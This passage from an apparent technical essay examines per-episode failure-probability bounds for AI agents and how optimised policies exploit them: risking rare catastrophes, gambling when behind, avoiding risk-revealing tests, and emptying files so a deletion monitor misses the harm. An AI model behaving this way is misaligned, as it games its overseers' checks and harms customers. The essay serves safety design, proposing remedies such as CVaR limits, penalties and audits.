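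Comparing these numbers without their units is misleading. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, with 100 failure conditions each at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, has a yearly risk of about three in 10,000. That is three times the benchmark for core damage, even though one in a billion is 100,000 times smaller than one in 10,000. The harms differ too, since a reactor can suffer core damage without hurting anyone outside the plant.

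*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on risk from limits on capability. A risk threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a capability that a system must not have unless further safeguards are in place. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the latter when making decisions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also has developers define risk levels in terms of capabilities, and lets them add risk estimates. Neither document gives a per-episode δ.

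To see what such a δ might look like, suppose a regulator applies HSE's limit for major accidents to an agent that controls industrial equipment. A single bad episode could kill 50 people, and the agent runs a million episodes a day, or 365 million a year. Under the union bound, the limit for each episode is

δ = (1/5,000) / 365,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1.8 trillion

If each episode has 1,000 actions, the limit per action is about one in 1.8 quadrillion. By the 3/δ rule, the developer would need about 5.5 trillion episodes without an accident to verify the limit per episode, which would take 15,000 years at a million episodes a day. If use of the agent grows tenfold, the limit per episode becomes ten times stricter, even though the agent has not changed.

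The union bound gives the strictest δ that the regulator could need. Suppose all the accidents came from one shared fault, which appeared in one year out of 5,000 and made every episode in that year fail. The yearly probability of at least one accident and the average failure probability per episode would then both be one in 5,000. Depending on how failures cluster, a per-episode probability anywhere from one in 1.8 trillion to one in 5,000 can be consistent with the same yearly limit. However, setting δ at one in 5,000 would be a poor choice because it allows 365 million failures in the bad year.

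The same dependence can make a limit per person too weak. Suppose an agent adjusts insulin doses once a day for each of a million patients, and HSE's upper limit of one death per 10,000 people per year applies. The limit per episode is then one in 3.65 million, which allows 100 deaths a year. If the failures are independent, about two patients die each week. If they all come from faulty updates that each kill 1,000 patients, such a disaster happens once every ten years on average, about 500 times as often as HSE's limit for major accidents would allow. The developer could reduce this risk by giving each update to 1% of patients first. If the developer detected every fault at that stage, a faulty update would kill about ten people instead of 1,000, and average deaths would fall from 100 a year to one.

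## Can a policy meet the bound and still be unsafe?

Suppose a developer has chosen δ sensibly, has the right model of the world and has run enough tests to show that p ≤ δ. The agent may still do things that nobody who agreed to the bound would accept, because P(C > d) ≤ δ limits only how often the cost exceeds d. It doesn't limit how bad the failures are, or require the agent to avoid those it could easily prevent. These gaps matter most when the developer trains the agent to maximize reward within the bound, because training tends to produce policies that exploit any gap that increases reward.

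### A catastrophe can pass where a trifle fails

Let d = 100 and δ = 1%. Policy A destroys everything a customer has stored, at a cost of 1,000,000, in 0.9% of runs. Policy B causes a cost of 101 in 1.1% of runs. Neither policy causes any cost in its other runs. A meets the bound and B breaks it, although A's average cost is 9,000 and B's is about 1.1.

An optimiser may even favour a policy that leaves a catastrophic risk in place. Suppose a file agent faces two hazards, each of which strikes in 1% of runs and never in the same run. One would destroy a folder of drafts, which takes a minute to back up, and the other an archive, which takes five hours. Backing up either one cuts the probability of failure from 2% to 1%, so the agent chooses the quicker backup and leaves the archive exposed.

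Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, model an investor who must keep the probability of ending below a set level of wealth at or below δ. In moderately bad markets, the best strategy keeps wealth exactly at that level. It leaves the investor unprotected in the worst markets, which have a total probability of exactly δ, because protection costs most there. Protection in the moderate cases also uses up money, so in the worst markets the investor loses more than one with no limit would. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg extended this model and found that investors with such limits tend to make markets less volatile, but in some cases make extreme losses more likely. Both results come from models of idealised markets, not from records of what banks did.

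One remedy is to set several limits at rising severities, for example:

- P(C > 100) ≤ 1%
- P(C > 10,000) ≤ 0.01%
- P(C > 500,000) ≤ one in a million

Policy A now breaks the second and third limits. But the limits are hard to test, because by the 3/δ rule, checking the third alone takes about 3 million runs without a failure of the size it covers.

The other remedy is to limit CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction δ of runs. At δ = 1%, A's CVaR is 900,000 and B's is 101, so a cap of 100 rejects both policies, though it rejects B only narrowly. According to *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024), the Basel III banking accord replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, as the official measure of market risk, because value-at-risk doesn't capture the size of losses in the tail.

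A CVaR limit can also fail if the agent's own penalty doesn't grow with the harm. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) studies traders who share in the gains but at worst lose their jobs. A loss of size L with a small probability ε adds only about εL/δ to CVaR. In many standard market models, buyers pay far more than εL for protection against the very worst events, and this markup rises as the events get rarer and worse. A trader can therefore stay within the limit while collecting premiums for protection against larger and rarer disasters. Armstrong and Brigo proved that in such markets a CVaR limit doesn't reduce the trader's best achievable expected utility.

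An agent has a similar incentive if its training reward is zero for every failed task, however much damage it did. It can exploit this only if its environment also offers large rewards for accepting a tiny chance of disaster. Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting the average of a penalty that grows faster than the loss, such as the square of the loss. They found that this can restrain the trader even if the penalty grows only slightly faster than the loss.

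### Spending the whole allowance

Regulators may think of δ as a maximum that a good operator stays well below, but an optimiser uses as much of it as pays. Brázdil and colleagues trained a simulated robot to collect gold in mazes where traps could destroy it, and measured how often this happened over 1,000 runs. In the smallest maze, the robot used most of what it was allowed:

| Allowed failure probability | Measured failure rate | Average payoff |
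|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40.0 |
| 10% | 9.4% | 46.8 |
| 25% | 19.6% | 52.4 |

At 25%, every surviving run earned 70, which suggests that the robot was already taking every risk worth taking. In a larger maze, where taking risks earned almost nothing extra, the measured rate was only 0.5% even with no limit.

The policy with the highest expected reward under the bound may be one that acts recklessly at random. Suppose one policy gets a reward of 5 and never fails, while another gets 100 and always destroys the customer's archive. With δ = 1%, the best policy follows the destructive one with probability 1% and the safe one otherwise, which raises the expected reward from 5 to 5.95. Like the earlier 50/50 mixture, it combines a cautious and a bold policy. It meets the bound even though, in one run out of 100 on average, the agent follows a policy that is certain to destroy the archive. Forbidding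 the agent to randomise may not help, because it could choose between the policies using the last two digits of a file's timestamp instead.

An optimiser treats the harm limit d in the same way. If an outage counts as a failure only after 60 minutes, neither a 5-minute outage nor a 59-minute one counts, so the agent will choose the longer one if it brings any extra reward.

The best remedy is to charge a price for each failure as well as limiting the failure rate:

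maximise E[R] − λp subject to p ≤ δ

In the archive example, any λ above 95 makes the penalty for the destructive policy outweigh its extra reward. If the designer sets λ too low, the limit still holds. A small penalty on every unit of C would also discourage harm below d. British safety regulation similarly requires operators whose risks are already below the Health and Safety Executive's upper limits to reduce them further, as far as is reasonably practicable.

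### After the limit is broken

Once a run's accumulated cost exceeds d, the run counts as a failure, and further harm doesn't change that. Suppose an agent is repairing a service with a 60-minute outage limit, and the outage has reached 61 minutes. The agent can finish with a careful method that adds 5 minutes of outage, or with one that takes slightly less work but adds 10 hours. Both leave p unchanged, so an agent that maximises reward under the bound chooses the method that takes less work.

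The exact algorithms described earlier produce this behaviour because they combine all totals above d into a single "failed" level, so they treat 61 minutes the same as 661. Brázdil and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that failure ends the run, which is rarely true of a software agent. In Basak and Shapiro's model, the investor's final wealth is either at least the required level or well below it, because under the constraint a narrow miss is no better than a large one.

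A designer can make the assumption true by stopping the agent when it reaches the limit and handing the task to a person. This requires an accurate running measure of C and a safe way to stop, which may not exist if the agent is halfway through moving a database. If the agent has to continue, the designer should keep penalizing it for each further unit of harm.

### Gambling when behind

An agent may also take large risks shortly before it reaches the limit. Suppose the outage has lasted 55 minutes. A careful repair will take exactly 10 more minutes, for a total of 65. A forced restart has a 30% chance of restoring the service in 2 minutes and a 70% chance of causing another 10 hours of outage. An agent that maximises its chance of staying within 60 minutes chooses the restart, which adds about 421 minutes of outage on average, compared with 10 for the repair.

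Kane and Simmons (2012), in *Risk-Variant Policy Switching to Exceed Reward Thresholds*, designed an algorithm that deliberately gambles in this way. They compare it to a losing hockey team that replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which improves the chance of a draw but makes a heavier defeat more likely. The algorithm starts with several policies that take different amounts of risk, and estimates the distribution of future rewards for each policy in each state. At every step, it calculates how much more reward it needs to reach the target and follows the policy most likely to earn at least that much. It therefore takes more risk when it is behind and less when it is ahead.

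One of Kane and Simmons's tests used a Super Mario game. The riskier policies tended to keep pursuing coins and monsters instead of moving on, which could raise the score but gave the character more time to get killed. An agent that switched between policies was more likely to win than one that always used the risk-neutral policy. This is the right behaviour in a game where the margin of defeat doesn't matter, but it may be wrong for a system that can have outages, because the length of an outage matters.

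One remedy is to also penalise the amount by which C exceeds d. In the outage example, suppose the agent minimises its failure probability plus 0.001 for each expected minute beyond 60. The careful repair scores 1 + 0.005 = 1.005. The restart scores 0.7 + 0.001 × 0.7 × 595, or about 1.12, so the agent chooses the careful repair.

### Assessing the risk once, at the start

Whether an agent meets the limit can depend on when someone assesses the risk. In an extreme case, one customer in 100 stores files in an old format, and the agent always destroys those files but never harms anyone else's. Before a customer is assigned, the risk of harm is 1%, so the agent meets a limit of δ = 1%, even though harm is certain once it opens the old files.

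Brázdil and colleagues keep the overall probability of failure within a limit, δ, by recalculating the agent's allowance after each step. In their example, δ is 60% and the first action fails half the time. If the agent survives, its remaining allowance is 20%, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. But the same calculation increases the allowance in unlikely situations. If δ is 1% and the agent takes no risk elsewhere, its allowance in a situation it has a 1% chance of reaching is 1%/1%, or 100%.

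Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that constraints on averages can conflict with Bellman's principle, which says that a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal in every state it reaches. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's example. A system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, averaged over all runs. Half of all runs lead to a part of the system that spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. In the other half, the agent chooses between an option that earns $10 per step and one that earns $20 but spends 10% of its time in bad states. Although 10% is below the limit, choosing the $20 option would bring the average over all runs to 15%. The agent must therefore take the $10 option, even though it already knows that it is not in the part with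 the 20% rate.

Chong and colleagues give another example in which the limit becomes too loose. Someone wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time on average, and will be broke 20% of the time if they save. They also have a 1% chance of winning the lottery. If they won, they could squander everything and be broke all the time, and the average would still be only 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 100% = 20.8%, well within the 30% limit. The limit restrains a winner less as winning becomes less likely.

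Haviv recommends requiring the limit to hold in every run, except for a set with probability zero. This prevents the lottery winner from squandering the money. But no policy can comply in Haviv's example, because half of all runs spend 20% of the time in bad states. Chong and colleagues suggest applying the limit separately to the consequences of each decision and leaving out whatever the agent can't affect. The agent can then take the $20 option. For the file agent, this would mean a separate limit for each kind of task, which would rule out a policy that is certain to harm customers with old files.

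Some work in finance supports assessing risk repeatedly. In *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020) consider the same kind of trader as Armstrong and Brigo. A limit on the final outcome alone has no effect on this trader, but a limit that applies throughout the trading period caps how much the trader can invest at any moment, which restrains the trader if the limit is strict enough relative to the asset's return per unit of risk. However, they argue that even this limit can fail if the trader can trade derivatives, because the trader can keep renewing risky contracts while complying at every check.

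### Assessing it at each step can reward ignorance

Repeated assessment has a different fault, which is that it gives the agent an incentive not to find out about risks. Suppose δ is 5% and an action brings a reward of 10 with a 4% risk of harm, so the agent may take it. The agent could first run a test, which doesn't itself reduce the reward, that would show a 40% risk one time in ten and no risk otherwise. If the test shows the 40% risk, the limit forbids the action and the agent gets no reward. Testing therefore lowers the expected reward from 10 to 9, so an agent that maximises reward won't test, even though testing would eliminate the harm.

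The table adds two other tests, both also free.

| Information | What the agent may learn | Expected reward | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing: the risk is 4% | 10 | 4% |
| Rough test | A 40% risk in 1% of cases, about 3.6% otherwise | 9.9 | 3.6% |
| Better test | A 40% risk in 10% of cases, none otherwise | 9 | 0% |
| Perfect test | Certain harm in 4% of cases, none otherwise | 9.6 | 0% |

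The perfect test is worth −0.4 and the rough test −0.1. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) also gives an example in which perfect information and sample information both have negative value, and perfect information is worth less.

Free information ordinarily can't make an agent worse off. The standard reason, given in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), is that the agent can always ignore it. Here the agent can't ignore a test that shows a 40% risk, because the limit then forbids the action. A chance constraint also violates the independence axiom, and the paper credits the economist Peter Wakker with showing that such violations can make people averse to information.

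Blau's example started a long dispute. Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, responded with *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. In 1985, Jagannathan replaced the constraint with a utility function and showed that information then behaves normally. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that this changes the problem and so doesn't refute Blau's example. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

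LaValle's objection seems right. Suppose the designer replaces the 5% limit with a penalty λ for each failure. Acting without the better test is worth 10 − 0.04λ, and testing first and refusing after a bad result is worth 9. If λ is above 25, the agent prefers to test. If λ is below 25, the agent would act even at a 40% risk, so the test makes no difference. Under this penalty, information never makes the agent worse off, but the failure probability no longer has a limit.

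Assessing the risk once, before the test, also removes the incentive to avoid testing. The agent can test, find a 40% risk and act anyway, because the probability of harm, as assessed before the test, is still 4%. The designer therefore has to choose between an agent that may act despite knowing that the risk is high and one that has an incentive to avoid testing.

The best solution is probably to assess each decision but not let the agent choose what it knows. The designer can require the agent to make certain checks before anyone assesses the risk, such as looking for a backup before deleting a file. But the designer must anticipate which checks are worth making, and an agent that benefits from ignorance may still do them badly.

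### Harms that the detector misses

In practice, the bound applies to harm that someone or something detects. Suppose a file agent's monitor counts deleted files. If the agent empties a file but leaves its name in the folder, the customer loses the contents but the monitor records no harm. If the monitor misses a share m of harmful runs and raises no false alarms, the observed failure rate is q = (1 − m) × p, so the true rate is

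p = q / (1 − m)

With an observed rate of 0.1% and m = 90%, the true rate is 1%. If m were fixed and known, the designer could allow for it by requiring q ≤ (1 − m) × δ.

But training against the monitor increases m, the fraction of harm that the monitor misses. Suppose that before training the agent deletes files in 1% of runs and empties them in another 0.2%, and the monitor detects only the deletions, so m is a sixth. Training reduces deletions to 0.1% but leaves the rate of emptied files at 0.2%. The true rate of harm is now 0.3%, and m is two thirds. A developer who still assumed that m was a sixth would estimate the true rate at 0.12%.

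The agent might also learn to empty the files that it used to delete. The true rate would then stay at 1.2% while the observed rate fell from 1% to 0.1%. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to hide anything. If emptying a file frees as much disk space as deleting it, and the developer penalises only deletion, training favours emptying.

The remedy is for people to examine a random sample of runs after training, including runs the monitor passed, and to keep the results out of further training. By the 3/δ rule, they need to examine about 3,000 runs and find no missed harm to show that the monitor misses harm in fewer than 0.1% of runs. Planting known harms and counting how many the monitor catches takes less work, but it measures m only for the kinds of harm the tester thought to plant.

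### One safeguard among several

Critics and defenders of chance constraints have long disagreed about how much such examples prove. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared chance constraints with models that include decisions made after the uncertainty is resolved. They found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with enough care, and called the technique "seriously deficient" for modelling. Charnes and Cooper (1983) replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* that the critics had condemned all chance constraints from one very simple artificial example, and had analysed it wrongly.

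The examples in this section are simple and artificial. They show what behaviour a bound permits, but not how often a trained agent would behave that way. A defender of the bound can add that developers can combine it with limits on severe harm, a penalty for each failure, a rule for stopping the agent, compulsory checks and human audits. The bound could then be useful as one of several safeguards, even though a policy can meet it and still be unsafe.

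This defence is strongest when the developer uses the bound only as a final check. If training never used the bound, there is no special reason to expect a policy that fails in 0.9% of runs to concentrate its failures where the bound doesn't count them. If the developer trains the policy to maximise reward under the bound, or retrains until a policy passes, the resulting policy is much more likely to exploit what the bound leaves out.

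The other safeguards must also catch different failures. If the same monitor counts the failures, applies the penalty and triggers the shutdown, but only detects deletions, an agent can avoid all three by emptying files instead.
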